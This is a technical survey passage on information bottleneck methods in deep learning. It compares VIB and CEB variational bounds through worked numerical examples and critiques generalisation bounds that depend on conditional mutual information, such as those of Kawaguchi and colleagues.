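VIB with a standard normal prior gives a penalty of 2.44 nats, of which 1.41 nats are slack, more than the I(X;Z) that the penalty is meant to measure. The best Gaussian prior has mean 0 and variance 4.5, the overall variance of Z, and reduces the penalty to ½ ln(4.5/0.25) = 1.45 nats. An encoder can get the same value with a standard normal prior by dividing Z by √4.5, which changes none of the information terms. Rescaling can't remove the remaining 0.41 nats of slack, because the distribution of Z has two peaks and a Gaussian has only one.

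A mixture prior does remove it. The average of the two CEB priors has peaks at −2 and +2 and equals p(z) exactly, and the VIB penalty falls to 1.03 nats. Evaluating this mixture doesn't require the label. However, the divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no simple formula, so the program has to estimate it by computing log p(z|x) − log r(z) at the sampled z, which adds noise to the gradients.

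Slack can also change which encoder training favours. A second encoder, identical except that its class centres are at ±1, still has 0.347 nats of information within each class, but its classes overlap more, so the best decoder's error rate rises from 0.2% to 7.9% and H(Y|Z) from 0.007 to 0.193 nats. The table gives each penalty for both encoders, and the full loss at β = 0.5 or the matching λ = 1, assuming an ideal decoder.

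| Penalty | Value at ±1 | Value at ±2 | Loss at ±1 | Loss at ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact I(X;Z) | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| VIB, standard normal prior | 0.94 | 2.44 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| VIB, best single Gaussian | 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| VIB, mixture of two Gaussians | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| CEB, matched class-conditional priors | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The exact objective, CEB and VIB with the mixture all give the lower loss to the encoder with well-separated classes (centres at ±2). VIB with a single Gaussian gives the lower loss to the encoder whose centres are closer together. Moving the centres together reduces the single-Gaussian penalty by 0.55 nats, although Z loses only 0.19 nats of information, all of it about the label. This reversal occurs only under fairly strong compression, at β above about 0.34.

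### Which bound is tighter

Fischer and Alemi (2020) argue in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* that CEB "can be thought of as a tighter variational approximation" to the information bottleneck than VIB. They observe that a class-conditional prior gives a tighter bound on I(X;Z|Y) than a label-free prior does. Since the conditional and unconditional objectives are equivalent, they conclude that CEB also bounds the original objective more tightly.

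The observation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. In the example, VIB with the mixture prior has a penalty of 1.03 nats, which is a very loose bound on I(X;Z|Y), at 0.347 nats. But the whole difference is label information, which the conversion between β and λ already accounts for. VIB with the mixture prior therefore bounds the original objective with no slack.

A fair comparison has to put both losses on the same scale. Let u be the slack of the VIB penalty, v the slack of the CEB penalty, and d the decoder's shortfall, meaning the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds H(Y|Z). Setting λ = β/(1−β), multiplying the CEB loss by (1−β) and adding the constant β·H(Y) gives

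VIB loss = exact objective + d + β·u

rescaled CEB loss = exact objective + (1−β)·d + β·v

Geiger and Fischer derive the same excess terms in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, but put the weight on the label information. The VIB loss minus the rescaled CEB loss is β·(d + u − v), so CEB is tighter when v is smaller than u + d. With a single Gaussian as the label-free prior and well-separated classes, u is large and CEB is usually tighter. Fischer and Alemi's claim holds for this comparison, which is the one most people have in mind.

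The result changes if VIB can use the average of CEB's class-conditional priors as its own prior. By Bayes' rule, these priors define a classifier that gives label y a probability proportional to p(y)·r(z|y). If d′ is this classifier's shortfall, the chain rule for divergences gives v = u + d′, and the difference between the losses becomes β·(d − d′). CEB is tighter if the trained decoder predicts labels worse than this classifier does, and VIB is tighter if the decoder predicts them better.

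Geiger and Fischer give one example where VIB is tighter, with a perfect decoder but priors from a restricted family, and another where CEB is tighter, with unrestricted priors but an imperfect decoder. They conclude that neither is always tighter. The difference can be tiny. If the class-conditional priors in the dog-and-cat example have variance 1 instead of 0.5 and the decoder is perfect, the slack is 0.097 nats for CEB and 0.092 for VIB with the averaged prior.

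They also prove two orderings that hold under extra restrictions. If CEB must classify with its own priors and VIB may use any average of them, the lowest VIB loss is never above the lowest CEB loss. The reverse holds if VIB must use a decoder and prior that together predict the true label frequencies, and CEB's family of priors includes those that Bayes' rule derives from that decoder and prior. If all the networks are powerful enough, every slack term approaches zero and the two bounds coincide.

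This bears on why CEB networks have outperformed VIB networks. Fischer attributed their higher accuracy to a tighter bound, but his VIB networks already had a fairly flexible prior, a learned, label-free mixture of 240 Gaussians. His CEB networks used one Gaussian for each of the ten classes. He also estimated a lower bound on I(X;Z) for both kinds of network and found nearly the same values at each compression strength.

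In the later paper, Geiger and Fischer reject the tighter bound as the explanation. They add that CEB networks that had to classify with their own priors were more accurate than unrestricted ones, even though a restriction cannot lower the lowest possible loss. This argument is not conclusive, because it concerns the lowest possible loss, not the loss reached in training, and the accuracy comparison covers only the largest networks. They also could not rule out that CEB is easier to optimise. Their preferred hypothesis is that the CEB loss gives representations useful properties that the information terms do not measure, such as making the label easy for a decoder to read out.

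### Classifying with the priors

The classifier that the class-conditional priors define can replace the decoder entirely. Fischer calls it the consistent classifier:

q(y|z) = p(y)·r(z|y) / Σ p(y′)·r(z|y′)

The network then needs parameters only for the encoder and the priors. At test time it evaluates z under every class's prior, so it still needs no label. In the dog-and-cat example, it gives a photograph with z = 0.5 a 98% probability of being a cat. If the priors had variance 1 instead of 0.5, the probability would be 88%.

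Since the decoder and the priors are now the same model, d equals d′. CEB with a consistent classifier is therefore the same objective, up to scale and a constant, as VIB with the averaged prior and the same classifier. The equivalence between the exact penalties thus also holds for their bounds. Both objectives have the same minimisers, although the optimiser's path may differ because the rescaling changes the size of the gradients.

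Fischer extends the idea to tasks where listing every possible output is impractical. His version normalises over the examples in the training batch instead of over all labels, so the network has to pick out the right example. The "label" can then be another image.

### A tighter VIB loss

*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) modifies a different part of the VIB loss, the label information term. The label information is H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and VIB drops H(Y) because the network can't change it. The paper instead subtracts the entropy of the decoder's predictions, capped at H(Y), from the loss. The resulting loss is lower than the VIB loss and is still an upper bound on the objective.

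The bound is tighter only in comparison with VIB without the constant H(Y). If H(Y) is kept, the VIB loss is at least as tight, because the term that Weingarten and colleagues subtract can never exceed H(Y). The compression penalty is also unchanged, with a standard normal prior. The new term does change training, because it rewards the decoder for less confident predictions. Weingarten and colleagues note its similarity to the confidence penalty, an existing regulariser that does the same thing. The higher accuracy they report relative to VIB is therefore better evidence for penalising confidence than for a tighter bound on compression.

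### Designing class-conditional priors

A class-conditional prior needs to be flexible enough to match its class. Suppose dogs fall into two breeds that the encoder places at −9 and −3, cats fall into two breeds at 3 and 9, and the encoder adds noise of variance 0.25. Within a class, Z carries information only about the breed, so I(X;Z|Y) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A single Gaussian per class has to cover both breeds, which makes the CEB penalty 1.81 nats. A label-free mixture of four Gaussians would have no slack, but neither would a mixture of two Gaussians for each class. The slack therefore comes from using a single Gaussian, not from conditioning on the label.

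Fischer's CEB networks used four-dimensional Gaussians that could represent correlations between coordinates, with a small network computing each class's mean and covariance from the label. Zha and colleagues learn a mean and a variance for each coordinate but no correlations. With such a prior, the bound on I(X;Z|Y) can't be tight when the coordinates of Z are correlated within a class. Training can tighten the bound by making the coordinates independent within each class, which is the assumption behind a naive Bayes classifier. Amjad and Geiger wanted that structure. Geiger and Fischer point out that the independence comes from the choice of prior, because neither I(X;Z) nor I(X;Z|Y) favours independent coordinates.

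Fischer and Alemi use the simplest version. The encoder's noise and all the priors have variance 1, and the only learned part of each class's prior is its mean. On average, the penalty is then half the squared distance between the encoder's output and its class mean, so training adds noise and pulls each image's encoding towards the centre of its class. If the encoder's outputs are Gaussian with variance w around the class mean in each coordinate, the penalty is w/2 per coordinate, while the true information is ½ ln(1+w). The two are close when w is small, but at w = 1 they are 0.5 and 0.347 nats, and the gap grows with w.

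Zhang and colleagues place the class means of their priors at the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. It is a line segment for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a regular tetrahedron for four. For K classes this requires at least K − 1 coordinates. The network learns the simplex's size, orientation and position, while the variance stays at 1. Fixing the variance makes little difference when all classes have the same spread, because the encoder can rescale Z to fit. In the dog-and-cat example the penalty is 0.44 nats with unit-variance priors, but multiplying Z by √2 and moving the centres to match brings it back to 0.347.

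Equal spacing gives training a symmetric starting point that doesn't depend on early, unreliable estimates of the class centres. It also treats every pair of classes as equally different, so any pair the encoder places closer together than the rest adds slack.

It is unclear whether the simplex shape helps. Zhang and colleagues compared several versions on microscope images of blood cells, using 1% of the training data and both penalties at once. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, was 72.1% with the simplex, 71.6% with means initialised from the data and 71.4% with random ones. The standard deviations were 1.4 to 1.7 points, so the differences are well within the variation between runs. Letting each class learn its own variance gave 71.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

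## Generalisation bounds that contain the conditional term

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap Δ(S) that holds for all but a small fraction δ of the training sets a learner might draw. One bound proposed for compressed representations contains 2^I(X;Z) and is false for trained encoders. Kawaguchi and colleagues later proved one that contains I(X;Z|Y), but it also needs a term for how much the encoder depends on the training data, and it has a multiplying factor that can be enormous.

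### The exponential conjecture

A 2019 manuscript by Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby, which Shwartz-Ziv reprinted in his doctoral thesis, argued for a bound of this form:

Δ(S) ≤ √[(2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose a learner picks one of N functions from a list fixed before it sees any data, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. By a standard result, the generalisation gap is then at most √[(ln N + ln(2/δ))/2n] with probability at least 1 − δ. An encoder sorts inputs into about 2^I(X;Z) groups, and a two-class decoder assigns one of two labels to each group. The number of possible decoders, N, is therefore about 2^(2^I(X;Z)), so log₂ N is about 2^I(X;Z).

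The count is exact for the breed encoder from the toy photographs, which has 16 equally likely groups and so 65,536 decoders. With 1,000 training photographs and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the gap to about 0.10.

The count can fail badly when some groups are much rarer than others. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, construct distributions with low entropy and a very long tail. Suppose that 99% of the time the input is the same photograph of a dog, and that the other 1% is spread evenly over about 2^92 photographs of cats. The input has 1 bit of entropy, so an encoder that copies it has I(X;Z) = 1. A learner that memorises the cats in its training set and calls everything else a dog makes no training errors but gets practically every new cat wrong, so its gap is 0.01. With a million training examples, the conjectured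 limit is 0.0017. The conjecture as written is therefore false even for an encoder that learns nothing from the data.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also proved a correct version of the conjecture for this setting. For two classes and a fixed input with H bits of entropy, (2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to keep the gap below ε. The entropy is in the exponent, as in the conjecture, but it is divided by ε. Their long-tailed distributions show that no better proof can remove the 1/ε from the exponent. At ε = 0.01 and H = 2 bits, the number of examples needed can reach 2^100.

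Tishby argued that rare inputs can be ignored because a photograph has so many parts that almost every photograph should be "typical", with a probability close to 2^−H(X). The theorem behind this argument applies only as the number of parts and the total entropy both grow without limit. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give the example of an input made of 2^30 independent parts, each switched on with probability 2^−30. If the parts are pixels, the image has an entropy of about 31 bits, but 37% of images are blank and 26% have more than one lit pixel, so their probabilities are not all close to a single value.

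### A compressed encoder that overfits

The larger problem is that the count covers only decoders and treats the encoder as fixed, whereas a deep network learns its encoder from the same training set. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give a counterexample that uses only two balanced classes and deterministic labels.

Suppose there are 2^32 equally likely photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, and the training set has 50,000 of them, about 25,000 of each. Let the encoder be a lookup table that outputs 1 for the cats in the training set and 0 for every other photograph. The decoder maps 1 to "cat" and 0 to "dog".

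On the 50,000 training photographs, Z is identical to the label, so I(Y;Z) and I(X;Z) are both 1 bit and Z is a minimal sufficient representation. An information bottleneck objective evaluated on the training set gives this encoder the best possible score, the same as it would give an encoder that can recognise cats. On new photographs, the network calls every cat a dog and is wrong half the time. Since Z has only two values, I(X;Z) can't exceed 1 bit under any distribution, so the conjectured limit on the gap is 0.0075, but the actual gap is 0.5.

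The conditional penalty fails here too. I(X;Z|Y) is exactly zero on the training set, and over all 2^32 photographs it is about 0.0001 bits.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues attribute the failure to the set of encoders available to the learner. An unrestricted encoder with two outputs can reproduce any labelling of any number of distinct inputs, and a limit on I(X;Z) does not reduce that freedom. They conclude that compression cannot guarantee anything without some further constraint. One suggestion is to learn the compressed features without labels, since the lookup table can't be built without them.

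Some earlier bounds hold for every encoder at once, including the 2010 result by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby on which Tishby and Zaslavsky relied. They avoid the counterexample by requiring a lot of data. Their constant is larger than 1/p(x) for the least likely input x, which is at least the number of possible inputs, and the training set has to be larger than the square of that number. For the toy collection of 128 photographs, this means more than 16,384 examples. By then the learner has seen every photograph many times, so a lookup table would make no mistakes.

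### The bound for a fixed encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues start with the case in which the encoder does not depend on the training set. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ(S) ≤ M·√[(I(X;Z|Y)·ln 2 + a)/n] + b/√n

The information is in bits, and ln 2 converts it to nats. The multiplier M depends on the loss and on how the values of Z are distributed within each class. For K classes it is

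M = max over y of Σ ℓ(z,y)·√(2K·p(z|y))

where ℓ(z,y) is the network's loss when the representation is z and the label is y, and the sum runs over the "typical" values of Z in class y. The term b is small when the training loss is low. The term a is

a = ln(2K/δ) + ln 2·[t + H(Z|X,Y)]

where t is a tolerance that comes from the definition of "typical".

The theorem suits transfer learning, where someone trains an encoder on a large public dataset, freezes it, and then fits only the last layers to a smaller dataset S. In this setting, Y in I(X;Z|Y) is the label of the new task.

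The H(Z|X,Y) inside a is the randomness that the encoder adds, and it is zero for a deterministic encoder. Since I(X;Z|Y) + H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|Y), the bound depends on the total entropy of Z within a class, however much of it is noise. In the three-coin-flip example, the label is the first flip. An encoder that copies all three flips has I(X;Z|Y) = 2 bits and no noise, while one that keeps the first flip and replaces the other two with new random flips has I(X;Z|Y) = 0 and 2 bits of noise. H(Z|Y) is 2 bits for both encoders.

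VIB and CEB compress by adding noise. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that networks are usually deterministic at test time, which removes the noise term. But the bound then contains the I(X;Z|Y) of the noise-free encoder, while the training penalty applied to the noisy one.

### How the proof works

The proof counts the groups into which the encoder sorts inputs, where the older argument counted decoders.

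1. Fix a class y. The quantity −log₂ p(z|y) averages to H(Z|Y=y) over the class. Call a value z typical if its −log₂ p(z|y) exceeds that average by at most t. The proof models a photograph as the product of its label and m independent nuisance variables, such as background and lighting. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a function of many independent variables strays from its average. It implies that a new input from the class has a typical z except with probability γ/√n, where γ is a constant that one can choose freely. The tolerance t grows with √m and with the largest change in log₂ p(z|y) that a single nuisance variable can cause.

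2. Every typical value has a probability of at least 2^−(H(Z|Y=y)+t). Probabilities sum to at most 1, so there are at most 2^(H(Z|Y=y)+t) typical values. For a deterministic encoder H(Z|Y=y) equals I(X;Z|Y=y), so there are roughly 2^I(X;Z|Y) typical values per class.

3. Because the encoder is fixed, sorting the training examples by label and by z is like rolling a loaded die n times, and the counts follow a multinomial distribution. If a face has probability p, its frequency falls short of p by more than √(2p·ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. For the inequality to hold for every face at once, δ has to be divided by the number of faces. The logarithm of that number is I(X;Z|Y)·ln 2 plus smaller terms, which is how the information enters linearly.

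4. The gap is the sum, over all faces, of the loss on that face times the shortfall in its frequency. Each shortfall is proportional to √p. Adding them up gives the multiplier M, and atypical inputs contribute the term b/√n.

Step 3 requires a fixed encoder. If the encoder had been trained on S, the faces of the die would depend on the rolls. The lookup table is an extreme case because it assigns its faces based on where every roll landed.

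### What the linear term is worth

Suppose there are 50,000 training images in ten balanced classes, and Z keeps the whole label. The label then accounts for log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of I(X;Z), and the rest is I(X;Z|Y). The table compares only the leading terms, omitting M, a, b and δ. The third column shows how conditioning alone would change the exponential form, and is not a published bound.

| I(X;Z) | √(2^I(X;Z)/2n) | √(2^I(X;Z\|Y)/2n) | √(I(X;Z)·ln 2/n) | √(I(X;Z\|Y)·ln 2/n) |
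|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 bits | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 20 bits | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

At 20 bits, the conjectured form gives 3.2, which is too large to constrain a loss between 0 and 1. The new leading term gives 0.015. Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing the exponential dependence with a linear one, which reduces 3.2 to 0.017. Conditioning on the label gives a further reduction of 9%, or 18% at 10 bits. By the identity, conditioning lowers the mutual information by at most H(Y).

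With conditioning, the term can reach zero while Z keeps the label, as in the first row. The numerical gain is modest because a does not vanish. With δ = 0.05 and ten classes, a is at least 6.0 nats and the label accounts for 2.3 nats, so removing the label from the sum lowers the square root by at most 15%.

The small numbers in the last column leave out M, so they are not bounds on their own. Take 20 bits again, and suppose Z has 2^20 equally likely values, each belonging to one class. A training set of 50,000 examples covers less than 5% of them. A decoder that memorises the classes of those values and guesses on the rest has no training error but is wrong on about 86% of new images, so no valid bound for this network could be as low as 0.015.

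The multiplier M makes up the difference. Each class has about 105,000 values of Z, and M is about 1,240 for this decoder. The full bound is 23, which is valid but too large to be useful, and larger than the 3.2 from the conjecture. Even a network that is wrong on 1% of the values in each class has M ≈ 14 and a bound of 0.27.

This is a general feature of M. The sum of √p(z|y) over all values of Z is at least 2^(H(Z|Y=y)/2), with equality when the values are equally likely. If the loss is bounded away from zero on most values, M grows exponentially with the information, at the same rate as the conjectured bound. In the example with 2^92 cats, M is about 2^47, which is why the example does not contradict the theorem.

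Kawaguchi and colleagues correctly describe M as constant up to logarithmic factors as n grows with the representation fixed, but M can still be large. They also prove that M does not depend on the number of possible values of Z if ℓ²·p, sorted from largest to smallest, falls off at least exponentially, which means that a few values must account for nearly all of the network's loss. That may be true of a good classifier, but the training set can't confirm it, because M includes the loss on values of Z that the training set doesn't contain. The linear dependence on I(X;Z|Y) is therefore an improvement only for networks that already do well on nearly all inputs.

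### When the encoder learns from the same data

Theorem 2 covers ordinary training, and it adds a measure of how much the encoder φ depends on the training set. This is the encoder-data information I(φ;S). For any hidden layer l, let φₗ be the network up to that layer and Zₗ its output. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

Qₗ = Mₗ·√[((I(X;Zₗ|Y) + I(φₗ;S))·ln 2 + aₗ)/n] + bₗ/√n

For the output layer, the whole network counts as the encoder and the conditional term drops out:

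Q = R·√[(I(φ;S)·ln 2 + a′)/2n]

where R is the largest possible loss. The bound holds for every layer at once, so the gap is at most the smallest of these values.

For one trained network, I(X;Z|Y) measures how much the representation of a randomly drawn new input reveals about that input once its label is known. I(φ;S) is a property of the training procedure. It measures how much the encoder reveals about the randomly drawn training set that produced it, so calculating it would require training on many different training sets.

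The lookup table does badly on this measure. It reveals which 25,000 of the 2^31 cat photographs were in the training set, and specifying them takes about 450,000 bits. The leading term is then 2.5 before the multiplier, so the theorem is consistent with the actual gap of 0.5.

The proof applies Theorem 1 to each member of a set of encoders that training is likely to produce. This set contains the trained encoder with probability at least 1 − δ and, for a deterministic training procedure, has about 2^I(φ;S) members. It depends on the data distribution and the training procedure but not on the particular S, so each encoder in it counts as fixed, as Theorem 1 requires. Dividing δ by the size of the set makes all the bounds hold simultaneously and adds I(φ;S)·ln 2 under the square root. A final union bound over the layers makes it valid to pick the best layer afterwards.

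Random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, add a further term H(φ|S) to a. The sum I(φ;S) + H(φ|S) equals H(φ), so noise in training, like noise in the encoder, can lower the information term, but the bound still includes the entropy. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that one may instead treat a run with a fixed random seed as deterministic, so that H(φ|S) is zero and I(φ;S) may be larger.

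Moving to a deeper layer raises I(φₗ;S), since more layers have learned from the data, and lowers I(X;Zₗ|Y), since each layer can only lose information about the input. At the input layer, the encoder copies the photograph, so I(φ;S) = 0 and the conditional term is H(X|Y), its largest value. At the output layer, only I(φ;S) is left, and the theorem reduces to a known type of bound. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, describe an example in which the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most of order I(φ;S)/(nε²), with φ the entire trained model. They add that I(φ;S) is even harder to estimate than I(X;Z). The new result in Theorem 2 is that a middle layer may give a tighter bound than the input or output layer.

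Choosing between I(X;Z|Y) and I(X;Z) has little effect on the bound when I(φ;S) is large. With 50,000 training examples, and leaving out M, a and b, the two information terms must total no more than about 720 bits, or 0.014 bits per example, to keep the bound below 0.1. If the encoder retained one bit about each example, the leading term would be 0.83. The conditional term is below 20 bits in the examples above, so I(φ;S) will usually dominate unless most of the encoder comes from other data. At a total of 720 bits, replacing I(X;Z|Y) with I(X;Z) adds at most 3.3 bits, which changes the bound by about 0.0002.

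Neither penalty directly controls I(φ;S). Training can even lower I(X;Z|Y) on the training examples by fitting the encoder more closely to S, which raises I(φ;S). Because of this trade-off, which Kawaguchi and colleagues point out, a low training penalty does not guarantee a small generalisation gap.

### Assumptions and reach

Both theorems assume that there are finitely many possible inputs and encoders, which is true on a digital computer, and that the loss is bounded. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, is bounded, but cross-entropy is not unless it is capped.

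When a deterministic encoder with continuous inputs makes I(X;Z|Y) infinite, Kawaguchi and colleagues round Z to a finite number of bins and add 2C to the bound, where C is the largest change in the loss that rounding can cause. Coarser bins lower the measured information but raise C, so widening the bins doesn't always tighten the bound. The same approach works when researchers add noise to Z only to measure information.

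The theorems show that compression is one way to get a small generalisation gap, but Kawaguchi and colleagues state that it is not "the only or necessary way". The hidden-layer bound allows for any decoder, including one that memorises a label for every value of Z, but real decoders are usually far more limited. A linear decoder with few inputs can generalise well from a representation that discards nothing. The multiplier M strengthens the common criticism that information bounds for deep networks are vacuous, meaning larger than any gap that could occur.

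Later work applies the bound in other settings. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) applies it to language models, with the question as the input, the model's reasoning as the representation and the answer as the label. Its proof bounds the conditional information and the noise entropy H(Z|X,Y) together, as the theorem requires, because a language model samples its reasoning at random. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies the bound to robots that learn from recorded demonstrations, with actions in place of labels. It also restates the exponential conjecture as a theorem about a policy trained on S, the case that the lookup table rules out. It concludes from these bounds that minimising I(X;Z) improves generalisation, but the conditional bound supports that only if I(φ;S) and M do not rise in the process.

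## Objections to mutual information as a measure of complexity

Most critics of mutual information as a complexity measure had I(X;Z) in mind. Since I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z), the conditional term is smaller by at most H(Y), so conditioning on the label does little when I(X;Z) is infinite or far larger than H(Y). Conditioning can still matter for objections about what the term counts.

### Infinite information in deterministic networks

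In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved that for a deterministic network with continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, like tanh or the sigmoid. This is because a number with unlimited decimal places can hold unlimited information. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Z = 2X, then Z reveals every decimal digit of X, and each digit carries about 3.3 bits.

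Conditioning on the label still leaves the mutual information infinite here, because it subtracts only a finite amount. The common ReLU activation is a partial exception, because it outputs zero for every negative input and can merge a whole region of inputs into one value. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that a ReLU network has a finite I(X;Z|Y) for infinitely many continuous input distributions.

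On a finite training set both terms are finite, but they may be uninformative. Suppose a network gives each of 50,000 training images its own value of Z. Then I(X;Z) on the training set is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, and with ten balanced classes I(X;Z|Y) is log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits. Neither changes as the weights move until two images share a value. Amjad and Geiger point out that the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot reduce either term.

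One reply is to round Z into bins, which adds an error term to the bound. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement in Z, bins of radius ε/(L√n) keep this term at 2ε/√n. The term then shrinks with n as fast as the rest of the bound.

The bound is then finite, but it may still be large. Suppose that L = ε = 1 and n = 50,000, that within each class Z has 100 independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1, and that distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Each coordinate needs about 112 bins, or 6.8 bits, so I(X;Z|Y) is about 680 bits. The added error is only 0.009. The leading term is about 0.10 before it is multiplied by M, which grows exponentially with I(X;Z|Y) unless the network's loss is concentrated in very few bins.

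The other reply is to add continuous noise to Z, as VIB and CEB do. This makes both terms finite, but their values then depend on the noise. Once the noise is small compared with the spread of Z, halving its standard deviation adds one bit per coordinate to both I(X;Z) and I(X;Z|Y). In a VIB or CEB network, the decoder has to work with the noisy Z, so the noise level affects prediction. If a researcher adds noise to a trained deterministic network only to measure it, the measured values depend partly on the choice of noise.

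Amjad and Geiger also consider measuring information in the predicted class Ŷ instead of in Z. With K classes, I(X;Ŷ) is at most log K, so they regard the compression term as useless in this case. Conditioning on Y doesn't help, because cross-entropy already penalises mistakes. For a deterministic network, I(X;Ŷ|Y) equals H(Ŷ|Y), which is zero for a perfect classifier and otherwise measures how scattered its mistakes are.

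### Information that a classifier cannot read

Reversibly scrambling Z doesn't change its mutual information with X or Y. For the toy photographs, let Z be a breed number from 1 to 16. A sorted numbering gives dogs 1 to 8 and cats 9 to 16, while an interleaved one gives dogs the odd numbers and cats the even ones. Both have I(X;Z) = 4 bits, I(Y;Z) = 1 bit and I(X;Z|Y) = 3 bits. A classifier with a single threshold gets the species right for all 16 breeds in the sorted numbering, but for at most 9 in the interleaved one.

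Amjad and Geiger give similar examples, including two single-neuron networks with identical information terms, only one of which still classifies a slightly perturbed input correctly. I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) both match in such examples, so their difference, I(X;Z|Y), matches too, and neither penalty detects the scrambling. Noise partly helps, because if it sometimes turns a 1 into a 2, the sorted code confuses two breeds of dog but keeps the species, while the interleaved code confuses a dog with a cat and loses label information.

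Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, take a more direct route. They first fix a family V of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and count only information that some member of V can use:

I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − min over f in V of E[−log f(Y|Z)]

If V contains every possible classifier, usable label information equals ordinary label information. If V contains only single thresholds, with one probability for each side, the sorted breed numbers have 1 bit of usable label information and the interleaved ones have 0.07 bits.

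The compression term measures how well V can predict arbitrary labels from Z when the labels are assigned to photographs within a single class, such as dogs. It averages this over all such labellings and over the classes. A classifier that can pick out arbitrary subsets of the dogs could also memorise the dogs in the training set, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

The decodable bottleneck conditions on the label, since each of these calculations uses examples from a single class. Its penalty is therefore a counterpart of I(X;Z|Y), although Dubois and colleagues introduce it as a replacement for I(X;Z). When V contains every classifier, the penalty is zero exactly when I(X;Z|Y) is zero. When V is restricted, the penalty can be zero even though I(X;Z|Y) is positive. Suppose Z has two coordinates, the species and the breed, and V can use only the first. Then I(X;Z|Y) is 3 bits, but the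 penalty is zero because no classifier in V can use the breed to overfit.

Dubois and colleagues consider a representation Z that has as much usable label information as any representation can and, among such representations, the lowest compression term. They prove that, if labels are deterministic, every classifier in V that minimises the training loss also reaches the best achievable test loss. Intuitively, no classifier in V can treat two dogs differently, so one that classifies the training dogs correctly also classifies all other dogs correctly.

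However, Z has to satisfy these conditions on the whole data distribution. The lookup-table encoder of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues satisfies them on the training set but fails on practically every new cat. The decodable bottleneck fixes the problem of unreadable information, but an encoder that overfits can still get a perfect score.

Dubois and colleagues add classifiers from V during training that try to predict random labellings within each class. They reverse the gradients from these classifiers, so the encoder learns to make them fail. They found that updating the encoder and the classifiers at the same time works if the magnitude of the representation can't grow without limit.

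### Bounds that are too large to use

The third objection is that existing information-based bounds are vacuous in most reasonable setups. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) raise it in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* and list three doubts about the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues.

The first doubt is that nothing prevents I(φ;S) from growing with the training set. For a network of fixed size, I(φ;S) cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, but a million 32-bit weights take 32 million bits. At that cap, with 50,000 training examples, the leading term of the bound would be about 21.

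Another objection is that the bound depends on the entropies H(Z|Y) and H(φ) rather than on information. This difference matters only when the encoder or the training procedure is random.

Their last doubt concerns the multiplier M, which they estimate could grow like 2^H(Z|Y). The growth is actually closer to 2^(H(Z|Y)/2), but this is still exponential, so the objection stands. Conditioning on the label reduces M by at most a factor of 2^(H(Y)/2).

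### Coding training and test representations together

Sefidgaran and colleagues propose a different measure of complexity. Draw a second set S′ of n fresh examples, which they use only in the analysis, and let the trained encoder produce representations for all 2n examples. Then choose a prior Q, a distribution over the whole list of 2n representations. The complexity is the average extra length needed to describe the representations with a code designed for Q:

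MDL(Q) = E D(p(z₁,…,z₂ₙ | inputs, encoder) ‖ Q)

Minimum description length (MDL) judges models by how briefly one can describe them. Q may depend on the encoder, the labels and the inputs, but it must be symmetric, meaning that its value stays the same when two examples with the same label swap representations. So Q cannot favour giving the training cats one representation and the new cats another.

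The restriction to the same label comes from the proof. The encoder and decoder both learned from the training set S, so swapping whole examples between S and the new set would change S and therefore the network. Sefidgaran and colleagues instead swap only the representations, together with the predictions made from them. Under Q, a wrong prediction for a cat is then as likely to fall on a training cat as on a new one. If there are k mistakes, the chance that all fall on new examples is roughly 2^−k. The real distribution of representations is not Q, and MDL(Q) measures the difference.

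Their first bound limits the expected gap for K classes to 2√[(2·MDL(Q) + K + 2)/n]. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, improve on it. Let h be the entropy of a yes-or-no variable in bits, and define

h_D(a,b) = 2h((a+b)/2) − h(a) − h(b)

which is zero when a = b and at most 2. For n ≥ 10 and any symmetric Q, they prove

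E[h_D(test error, training error)] ≤ (MDL(Q) + log n)/n + label-frequency term

In general h_D(a,b) is at least (a−b)², so the gap is at most of order √(MDL(Q)/n), as before. When the training error is zero, h_D(a,0) is at least a, so the test error is at most of order MDL(Q)/n.

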